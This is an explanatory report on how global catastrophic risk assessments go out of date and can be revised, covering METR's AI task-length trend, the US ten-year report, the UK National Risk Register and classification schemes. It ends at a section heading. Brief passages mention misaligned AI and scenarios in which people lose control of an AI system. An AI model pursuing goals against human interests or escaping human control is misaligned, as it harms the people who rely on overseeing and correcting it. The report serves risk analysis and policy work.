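# Methods for keeping global catastrophic risk assessments current as emerging technologies change

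## What is a global catastrophic risk assessment, and how does it go out of date?

A global catastrophic risk assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that some event will severely harm humanity worldwide, how bad the harm would be, and what could prevent it. The usual subjects are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change and dangerous new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and United Nations bodies commission these assessments, and university centres and charities produce their own.

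The events these assessments cover are very rare or have never happened, so assessors have too few past cases to calculate the odds as an insurer does for house fires. They work instead from smaller disasters, physical and biological models, and expert judgement. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to a journal issue on the subject, says that the pace of technological change makes some threats "dynamic and difficult to predict". An assessment of such a threat may be sound when it is finished and wrong a year later.

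### What counts as a global catastrophe

Researchers roughly agree on what kind of event counts as a global catastrophe but disagree about how large it has to be. The most widely used threshold, from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office, calls that figure relatively arbitrary and describes later attempts to improve on it. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, to single out catastrophes without historical precedent. In a world of 8 billion people, 25% is 2 billion deaths, 200 times the Bostrom and Ćirković figure.

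In practice, projects choose one of these. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge uses a threshold of approximately 10 million deaths in its bibliography of the field. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title gives no number. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", which leaves assessors to decide what is significant.

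The choice of threshold determines which events count as global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani give a range of about 7 million to as many as 20 million deaths from COVID-19, so the pandemic may or may not meet a threshold of 10 million deaths, and it falls far short of 10% of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive. On climate change, Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a passage from the first official US assessment that uses the death of 25% of the population as its threshold for a catastrophic health risk, and finds no published study suggesting a single mass-mortality event of that size. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, the same literature might well have led to a different conclusion.

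US law defines "existential risk" as human extinction alone. CSER also includes the collapse of civilisation, and the philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, even if people survived. Most authors treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. A probability means little unless the reader knows which of these it refers to. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani, writing in 2022, put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. They disagree about volcanoes, but their estimates also differ because they describe different outcomes.

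### The parts of an assessment

In an assessment of the risk from an asteroid, the asteroid is the hazard, the source of possible harm. Humanity's dependence on crops that need sunlight is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, because dust from a large collision could darken the sky and ruin harvests over whole continents. The likelihood is the chance of such a collision within a stated period, which assessors call the time horizon. The impact is the resulting loss of life and damage to society. Mitigation is anything that would lower the likelihood or the impact, such as a means of deflecting the asteroid or a large store of food.

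Some authors summarize this as hazard × vulnerability = risk. Neither term has agreed units, so the formula is less useful for calculation than as a reminder to consider both the hazard, such as an asteroid, and the vulnerability of what it threatens, such as the harvest. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work in the field tended to consider one large hazard at a time. Critics have since argued for adding exposure (who and what is in the hazard's path) and response.

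US law requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. This is useful because two risks with the same expected toll can call for quite different preparations. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 million people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion both have an expected toll of a million deaths. The law also requires an estimate of cumulative risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote the first assessment under the law.

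### Five ways of going out of date

The simplest way for an assessment to go out of date is to miss new evidence. CSER started its bibliography from an earlier list that included publications only up to 2013. Jehn and colleagues counted about 10 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk published in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Some mention the subject only in passing, but a reader who relied on the old list would still have missed most of the field.

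An estimate can also go out of date within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast made seven weeks earlier. The median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. In January, the best measured result had been about five hours. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached roughly 12 hours, and the forecast already looked "much too conservative". The forecast was about capability, not catastrophe, but anyone who had based a risk estimate on it would have had to redo it.

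Sometimes an assessment's classification scheme has no category for a new risk. CSER's scheme has one category for artificial intelligence and another for war or terrorism, but none for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Its guidance allows papers on these weapons to go in either category. Two careful assessors may therefore classify the same paper differently, and a count of the papers in one category will miss some that are about autonomous weapons.

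Political decisions can also make an assessment out of date by changing who might act. In December 2022, the US Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. A survey of American preparedness completed that November would have been wrong within weeks about who was responsible, even though the hazards had not changed.

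Finally, countermeasures change the risk itself. An assessment written before engineers can deflect a large asteroid will overstate the danger once they can. Countermeasures may also increase risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe John Halstead's work on whether research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would increase or reduce existential risk. Halstead found plausible arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

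These faults need different fixes. A new literature search will find missing papers, but it will not add a missing category and may well fail to reveal a change of government.

### How fast a figure can move: a worked example

The best-documented case of rapid change is in a measure of AI capability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour has a score of one hour. METR calls this score a "time horizon", but this report uses "task length" to avoid confusion with the time horizon of a risk assessment.

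Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. After *t* months it has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6).

At a doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can handle grows about 1.5-fold in two months and 10-fold in a year. A two-month-old assessment therefore describes models that could handle tasks about two-thirds as long as current models can, and a year-old assessment describes models that could handle tasks about a tenth as long. METR's original series, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling time of around seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. An assessor who used that older rate to update a figure would have underestimated task length by a factor of about three after twelve months.

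The formula is not suitable for long-range forecasts. Over the ten years between reports under US law, it gives growth of about ten-billion-fold.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's chart to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the November figure of 3.6 months, yearly growth is between 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

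The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

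Task length does not measure risk. It measures what a model can do under test, at a 50% success rate, mostly on software work with checkable answers. Results differ on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models came closer to the standard than those of a year before. Even a complete measure of capability would describe only the hazard. The risk also depends on who can use the model, whether the model or its user attempts something harmful, what safeguards are in place, and how badly society would be hurt. A tenfold increase in task length could therefore come with a far greater risk or almost no change in risk.

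The AI developer Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. METR drew on extensive non-public data from the company for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to prompt a closer look while the danger is still small.

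### Three ways of deciding when to revise

Most official assessments run on a schedule. US law calls for a report every ten years, and the World Economic Forum has issued a global risk report annually since 2007. Scheduled revisions happen even if nobody has noticed a change in the risks, and an office can budget for them. But the reports can become outdated between revisions. If readers consult a ten-yearly report at random times, it will be five years old on average.

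Continuous revision replaces one large periodic effort with many small ones. CSER's project repeats its search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, at regular intervals, and a machine-learning model trained on earlier human decisions predicts which of the new papers are relevant. This works well for evidence, which arrives in pieces, but less well for judgement, because somebody still has to read the new papers on pandemics, for example, and decide what they imply before the estimated probability of a pandemic changes.

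The remaining option is a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that requires assessors to look again before the next scheduled revision. Anthropic's early warning threshold can serve as one. Triggers focus effort on times when something has happened, but they cover only developments that somebody anticipated, and someone must have good enough information to tell that the threshold has been crossed. Even with unusual access, METR could only reach a judgment of "plausible". An institution can combine all three options by searching continuously for evidence, conducting a full review every few years and setting triggers for the fastest-moving hazards.

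More frequent revision is not always better, first because individual measurements are noisy. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would grow only 1.5-fold in two months and would take about nine months to get from 12 hours to 66. An assessor who revised a risk estimate every two months based on the latest model's score would mostly be recording measurement error. The trend across many models is more reliable than any single score, so it is a better basis for revision.

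Frequent revision also makes new estimates hard to compare with old ones. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, which made its estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns against directly comparing growth rates between the old and new versions over the whole period. Changing a definition causes the same problem. If an institution raised its threshold for a catastrophe from 10 million deaths to 10% of humanity between two editions, it would report a fall in catastrophic risk even though the world had not become any safer.

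Repeated updates also tire the people who do the work and the readers who receive yet another slightly different number. The effect on readers is hard to measure, but the labour is easier to estimate. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. The supply of specialists is also limited. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors writes many of the articles on global catastrophic risk. In 2020, output on pandemics rose while output on every other topic they tracked fell or stayed flat, probably because COVID-19 had drawn researchers away from other risks.

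## How often do governments revise their risk assessments?

The United States and the United Kingdom both publish official risk assessments, but the UK updates its assessment far more often. US law sets a ten-year interval. The UK government revises a classified assessment of national risks several times a year, and since 2023 it has published a version about every 18 months. However, the UK assessment covers only risks to one country, and its highest score for harm starts far below the level of a global catastrophe.

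### The American ten-year report

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 and appears in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security one year to send Congress a first report and requires another "every 10 years thereafter". The Secretary must coordinate with more than a dozen departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy, Health and NASA. Each report must list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, explain what limits the government's ability to assess them, and propose ways to assess the risk "on an ongoing basis in future years". The Act also requires the Secretary to add a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe to federal emergency plans.

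The first report was due by 23 December 2023. Pielke wrote on 13 November 2024 that it had been published two weeks earlier, which would be about ten months after the deadline. If the ten-year interval runs from that deadline, the next report is due in December 2033. The reporting requirement does not prevent the Secretary from revising the report sooner, but no event obliges the Secretary to do so.

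Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the Department of Homeland Security assigned to a research centre that RAND runs for it. For each hazard, they searched research databases for unclassified work and asked how the harm could come about, how severe it could be, how good the evidence is, and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. They judged severity by deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health. They looked beyond deaths because an event that kills relatively few people could still bring down governments.

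| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Constant or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Rising |
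| Pandemics | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The hazards that change least have the clearest odds. Over the 30 years that the Act asks about, the figures imply a chance of roughly 0.2% for a supereruption and about 3 in a million for the largest class of asteroid. Those odds will hardly change by 2033. The risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics are changing, but they have no comparable starting figure, so the next assessors may be able to say that these risks have risen or fallen but will struggle to say by how much.

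Willis and colleagues did not make probabilities their main product, partly because AI has no precedent and supereruptions have few, all in the distant past. For very new risks, they doubted that even a structured procedure for combining experts' judgements would give trustworthy numbers. They also thought that ranking such different processes by a single number would be more misleading than informative. These are good reasons, but the Act only partly allows for them. Congress asked for a probability for each threat where one is "reasonably feasible and credible", but it attached no such condition to the cumulative 30-year estimate, which RAND's summary does not give.

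The ten-year forecast that the Act requires partly covers the gap between reports. It works well enough for asteroids, but Willis and colleagues were too uncertain about AI to determine the size of the change in risk with any confidence. The forecast is therefore weakest for the hazard that is changing fastest. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can handle first appeared in 2025, but a report under the Act may not take it into account until 2033.

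The same delay applies to new hazards. The Act refers to "emerging technologies" in general, but Willis and colleagues assessed only AI and synthetic biology, and treated synthetic biology as part of the pandemic risk. If another technology became dangerous in 2028, the report would not cover it until five years later, unless a Secretary chose to act early.

Willis, the lead author, has continued to work on related questions. RAND's list of his publications, *Henry H. Willis*, includes a 2025 survey of how American adults see six global threats and a study of the capability to develop biological weapons, which demonstrates a "transparent, repeatable assessment method". Without a repeatable method, nobody can tell whether a revised assessment reflects a change in the risk or a change of analysts. Neither work is a new edition of the assessment. In its own summary, RAND calls for such risks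 to be continually identified and monitored, which a report every ten years cannot do by itself.

### The British register

The British government assesses risks in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. The energy department, for example, owns the risk of a national power outage. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes, and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Outside experts then challenge the work. The public register merges some of the most sensitive risks into groups and leaves others out.

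*Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, from the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes the 2023 edition as the eighth since 2008, following those of 2017 and 2020. Six editions therefore appeared between 2008 and 2017, about one every 1.8 years. The gaps then grew to about three years. The editions of January 2025 and July 2026 each came about 18 months after the one before. Judged by publication alone, the new process has made updates slightly more frequent than they were between 2008 and 2017.

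The classified assessment changed more. In January 2025 the government announced a "dynamic" process in which officials update risks "several times a year", according to a statement quoted in Professional Security's *What experts say about risks*. One round of updates took place in early 2025 and the next began that June. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes the updates as continuing "on a rolling basis".

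The first public edition under the new process, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), changed little. It kept the total at 89 risks and listed 11 key changes since August 2023. Most were revised scenarios, such as a new version of a cyber attack on hospitals. Only three changed a risk's score: attacks on infrastructure were rated less likely, disruption of oil trade routes more likely, and an outbreak of African swine fever more harmful. None of the 11 changes concerned AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear war.

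The July 2026 edition increased the total to 95 risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes seven additions: cyber attacks on water systems and on data infrastructure, other disruption of data infrastructure, a broad digital failure, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) also reports seven new risks but includes an attack on police systems, which the guide does not name. Since the total rose by only six, officials must also have removed, merged or recounted existing risks.

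The number of entries is a poor measure of danger. It rose from 38 to 89 between 2020 and 2023, largely because the government published risks previously listed only in the classified version.

Some revisions correct the assessors' earlier judgement and have little to do with events. Britain's 2025 matrix put a failure of the water supply in the lowest of its five impact rows. Within 18 months, the 2026 matrix had moved it to the highest, because further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. The Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) ranks it with a pandemic as the most severe risk in the register.

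Other changes are harder to interpret. Going by the numbers printed on the two matrices, the entry for a nuclear exchange that does not involve the UK or its allies moved from the 5–25% likelihood band down to the 1–5% band. This is one of the few entries that could describe a global catastrophe, and the guide's account of what changed does not mention the move.

### What the scores hide

The register scores likelihood from 1 to 5, using bands of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. If experts raised their estimate for a risk from 5% to 25%, its score could stay at 4, but a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% would move the score from 3 to 4.

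This affects the most important entry in the register. According to CIR Magazine's *UK government publishes National Risk Register*, the 2023 edition put the chance of another pandemic at 5–25%, and the 2026 edition has the same band. The estimate behind it may have stood still for three years or tripled. The band itself covers very different worlds. If the chance over five years is *p* and the risk stays constant, the chance over the 30 years in the American law is

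1 − (1 − *p*)⁶,

which gives 26% at the bottom of the band and 82% at the top.

Wide bands are defensible because experts can seldom tell a 10% risk from a 15% one, and with a finer scale they would be claiming precision they don't have. The government also gives each score a confidence rating, and in the 2025 register a line through each dot shows the uncertainty. For the new digital failure risk, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The main matrix shows this risk as one entry, at 5–25% and "significant". With that much uncertainty, only a very large change in a risk would be visible in its scores.

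The likelihood bands also cover different periods. Officials assess malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, over two years because these threats can change quickly. They base the likelihood on the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, and a new technology can change both capability and vulnerability within months. They assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, then plot both kinds of risk on the same chart. A 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year, while a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. A cyber attack and a flood can therefore have the same likelihood score even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

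The top score on the impact scale starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses, so a pandemic that killed 5,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 5 million. The scores also focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This is reasonable for national emergency planning, since a disaster at the top of the scale would already require all the government's resources. But the common threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is 10,000 times the minimum for the top score. A hazard could therefore grow from a national disaster into a threat to civilisation without its impact score changing, however often officials reassessed it.

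### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the expert panels

Seven editions of the UK's National Risk Register, from 2008 to 2020, used a pandemic scenario based on an illness like influenza. Officials reasoned that any new respiratory disease would spread in much the same way, so a plan for influenza would serve for others too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this reliance on a single scenario in its first report, in July 2024, and recommended considering several versions of each risk, how risks interact, and who would be hurt most in an emergency. More frequent revision would not have fixed the problem, because the government kept the same assumption through six revisions.

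In an update on the Inquiry's recommendations, the UK government (2025) said it had set up an advisory programme to challenge the assumptions behind the classified assessment. Five expert groups were in place by June 2025, and three more were planned. Several groups specialise in a kind of impact, such as human welfare, behaviour or essential services, so their members look at many different risks and are well placed to notice when two departments have scored similar harms differently. By 2026 each group had an independent chair. The Cabinet Office also says that pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

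The panels are a sensible response to the Inquiry, but it is hard to tell how much difference they make because the government's progress reports describe what the experts review but not how many scores the experts have changed. The experts' role is also limited to examining risks that departments submit, so they are more likely to catch a badly scored risk than one that no department has thought of.

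Changes to the method take longer. The government promised to begin a review in late 2025 of how the assessment handles multiple scenarios, and will apply the results starting in 2027, at least two and a half years after the Inquiry reported. It has also started a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that considers the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios. Until that work is finished, departments can update their numbers within months but will still be using much of the framework that the Inquiry criticised.

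### Where AI fits

The register covers acute risks, meaning events that need an emergency response. Since 2023 the UK government has treated slower problems separately, as chronic risks. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, examines 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, AI and engineering biology. According to the analysis, likelihood and impact scores work poorly for problems that build up over years. It draws instead on a literature review, workshops on possible futures, and a map of how the risks affect one another and could make emergencies more likely.

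The analysis is a "snapshot in time", and the government plans another before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. So the two technologies that most concern researchers on global catastrophic risk are in the document with the slower timetable. That timetable may suit the gradual effects of AI on jobs, but not a capability that can change greatly within a year. This difficulty already affects the analysis, which lists end-to-end encryption but does not assess it, on the grounds that the risk is evolving rapidly and under review.

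Two measures partly remedy this. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, affect an acute risk whenever they update it, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the AI risk register already covers them. He did not say how often the department revises it. Anyone who wants the British government's view of AI risk therefore has to combine three documents with different methods and timetables.

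### Has the delay become shorter?

One test of the new process is how long after an event the public register is updated to reflect it. Three cases have reasonably clear dates.

| Event | Change in the register | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 pandemic, early 2020 | Pandemic scenario no longer based on influenza, August 2023 | About three and a half years |
| Worldwide computer outage after a faulty CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | New risk of digital resilience failure, July 2026 | Two years |
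| Power failure in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Lessons added to the power outage risk, July 2026 | About 15 months |

The delays get shorter, but three cases are too few to show that the new process is the reason. The cases also aren't directly comparable, because adding lessons to an existing entry is easier than creating a new one. The CrowdStrike case is some evidence against the process. The January 2025 edition came out six months after the outage and mentioned it in the foreword, but the new risk did not appear until the following edition. Examples in the text can change much faster, though updating an example does not mean reassessing the risk. The July 2026 guide, for instance, mentions a hantavirus outbreak from that spring.

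Outsiders can see a revised assessment only when a new edition is published. With 18 months between editions, the average wait after an event at a random time is nine months, even if officials reassess the risk the same day. There used to be a further delay before publication. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that the 2023 register was based on a classified assessment from 2022. Officials may well have rescored digital failure in the autumn of 2024. If so, government departments and local emergency planners, who can use the classified version, had the new score long before businesses and researchers did.

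The public documents therefore show that the government has a faster procedure, but not that it notices changes sooner. The 2025 entries give a scenario, its assumptions and the response it would require, but not when each risk was last reassessed. Publishing those dates would reveal little sensitive information and would let outsiders measure the delay directly.

All three changes in the table followed something that had already gone wrong. Revising an assessment after an event, even quickly, would be of limited use for global catastrophes, because for the worst risks the first event may be the catastrophe itself.

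## How can risks be classified so that new technologies still fit?

Assessors need a category for a risk to record it before its first disaster. Most official assessments use a list of named hazards, such as the six in RAND's American report. A list is practical because a department can take charge of each hazard, specialists know which evidence to search, and readers understand the entries without training. It works badly when a technology is new, fits under two entries, or affects several of the listed hazards.

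Taggart (2023), in *Taking stock of systems for organizing existential and global catastrophic risks*, groups proposed schemes by whether they classify risks by their consequences, their source, or the way they unfold and interact with human systems. Taggart recommends classifying by consequences to set priorities and by source to plan prevention. Schemes that follow the whole process are more useful for planning response and resilience.

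### Where a list of hazards fails

A technology that nobody expected has no entry. Adding one is easy, but only once someone has noticed the gap.

Combined risks are harder to classify. In an introduction to disaster research, Nathaniel Cooke imagines terrorists motivated by climate change, inequality and misinformation spread with AI. They engineer several pathogens and release them at airports, and humanity dies out largely because governments respond badly. Cooke asks whether that would be "extinction from synthetic biology". Anyone keeping a list of risks has to decide whether to put this scenario under one heading, several, or none.

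That choice changes the totals. Suppose that over 30 years there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI and a 3% chance of one involving an engineered pathogen, and that a third of each figure comes from the same scenario, a pathogen designed with AI. The combined chance is about 5%. An assessor who adds the two entries gets 6%, and if the AI and pathogen teams each leave the shared scenario to the other, the total is 4%. US law requires a cumulative estimate, so American assessors can't avoid this problem.

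A technology can also raise some risks while lowering others. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give the example of AI surveillance. It could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or expose nuclear weapons that are safe from attack only while they are hidden. Adding an entry for AI surveillance would not be enough, because assessors would also need to revise the existing entries, lowering the pandemic risk and raising the nuclear risk.

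Splitting AI into smaller categories does not remove the overlap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides AI risks into five areas, including misuse, critical systems, and catastrophic and existential risks. A criminal attack that shut down a continent's power grid would belong in all three, because the first two describe a kind of harm and the third describes its severity.

### Sorting by what breaks and how the harm spreads

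Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from what people need in order to survive. They break each catastrophe into three parts:

- **A critical system fails.** This is any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. There are seven groups, from physical systems and human cells up to ecosystems and technology-based systems such as food supply.
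- **The failure spreads worldwide.** A regional crop failure is not a global catastrophe. Harm can spread through nature, as dust does in the atmosphere, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms.
- **Prevention or mitigation fails.** The failure may lie with individuals, with relations between people, with institutions, or at a level above any one institution.

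If nobody can deflect an asteroid, its impact could spread dust around the world and block enough sunlight to ruin the food supply. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A hazard list gives these three threats separate entries and probably separate experts. This scheme groups them together, which makes it obvious that producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Avin and colleagues add that such a measure does not automatically deserve priority, since cost and probability also matter.

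New technologies fit this classification fairly easily because people depend on the same food, water and health whatever threatens them. At its coarsest level, the classification has seven groups of systems, three of spread and four of failure, which make 84 combinations. Assessors can search these for dangers that nobody has studied, though many of the empty combinations will describe risks that cannot occur.

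The scheme is harder to use in full. Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a table of systems and spread mechanisms but left out prevention failures, because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. In their example, a "natural pandemic" could begin with poor monitoring of animal diseases or with a laboratory accident. A laboratory accident is not natural, so the label hides a difference that matters for prevention. They also wanted experts to update the scheme regularly by sending short summaries to a central repository, with editors to keep the language consistent.

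### Sorting by weakness

Liu and colleagues give more attention to the society that a hazard strikes. They define exposure as the interface between a hazard and a vulnerability, so that an earthquake becomes a risk only where there are weak buildings in an earthquake zone. They then sort both vulnerability and exposure into four types. In the case of vulnerability, these are:

- **Ontological:** it comes with being human, such as the need for food.
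- **Passive:** it results from a failure to act, such as having no asteroid defence.
- **Active:** it results from careless action, such as using the same flawed computer chips everywhere.
- **Intentional:** someone maintains it on purpose, as when an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret in order to exploit it.

Passive, active and intentional vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, so a vulnerability's type helps suggest a remedy, such as funding for a missing defence or a policy change for a deliberate weakness. The scheme also covers catastrophes that begin with a small shock to a fragile society, which a list of spectacular hazards would leave out.

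It is less clear where a technology belongs. Liu and colleagues describe AI as a hazard, but also list misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) as an intentional vulnerability and AI as an indirect exposure. Each placement is defensible, but two assessors could easily classify the same system differently.

Cooke's version adds people's capacity to cope and their response, which can make matters worse. Cooke warns that these factors overlap and cautions against treating them as an equation to fill with numbers. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) instead lists properties that dangerous hazards share, such as technological origins and the ability to bypass established response capacity. An assessor can check a hazard against this list before the hazard has an agreed name or a responsible department.

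### Seven dimensions for AI risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by its position on seven dimensions. The last column of the table below gives Chin's values for AI-assisted attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Dimension | Possible values | Value for these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
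| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to outsiders | Internalized (mainly those involved) |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

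The values allow 192 profiles, so an assessor can describe a new AI risk immediately without inventing a category. Many values also come with suggested countermeasures. For intentional misuse, for example, Chin recommends that AI companies check who their customers are.

Chin then maps a pathway from hazard to event to consequence. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological molecules or organisms, and a malicious user uses its output to design, produce and release a biological agent. Someone could intervene at each step.

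The coding is less reliable than it looks in the table. Chin codes the harm from these attacks as internalized, but a pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack, which fits Chin's definition of external reach. Chin codes the entity as "humans", although the scheme has a value for humans and AI acting together. For the gradual loss of human control over AI, Chin codes competency and order as variable in the text but as competent and first-order in the summary table. If one author's codes differ within a single paper, those of several assessors over ten years will probably differ more. Written coding rules and a second independent coder would help keep the codes consistent.

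### One case under four schemes

Suppose a small group uses an AI tool to help design a contagious pathogen and then releases it. Travellers carry it around the world, and several governments respond too slowly. The codes for the seven dimensions below are Chin's, and the other rows apply the published schemes to this case.

| Scheme | Classification | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
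| Hazard list | Pandemic, AI, terrorism, or several of these | Which departments and specialists to involve | How AI and biology combine |
| Systems, spread and prevention | The human body; a self-copying pathogen carried by travel; failed safeguards | Defences that work against any pandemic, such as limiting contact | How much AI helped |
| Vulnerability and exposure | Indirect exposure through useful technologies; weak global institutions; public distrust | Weaknesses that society could repair before an attack | Whether attacks have become easier |
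| Seven dimensions and a pathway | Intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized, first-order | Steps at which someone could stop the attack | The state of hospitals, and the likely death toll |

If a better AI tool made the design step much easier, most of the entries in the two middle rows would stay the same, because the pathogen would still attack the body and spread by air travel, and public distrust would be no greater. These schemes can accommodate new technology partly because they leave out much of what is new about it. An assessor who used only these schemes could therefore miss the increase in risk.

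Chin's pathway includes the change in its design step. It also shows where the evidence is disputed. Chin cites a review that found no support for the idea that public language models significantly increase biological risk, and a study that found they could give motivated attackers significant guidance. Specialised biological tools combined with language models present a clearer danger. But the seven dimensions alone would not distinguish this case from very different ones, since Chin gives AI surveillance by an authoritarian government a similar profile.

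A sensible compromise is to keep the hazard names, which departments need, and add separate fields for the affected system, the means of spread, the failed safeguards and the role of AI. A search for either AI or pandemics will then find an AI-assisted pathogen, but it will count only once in the total.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

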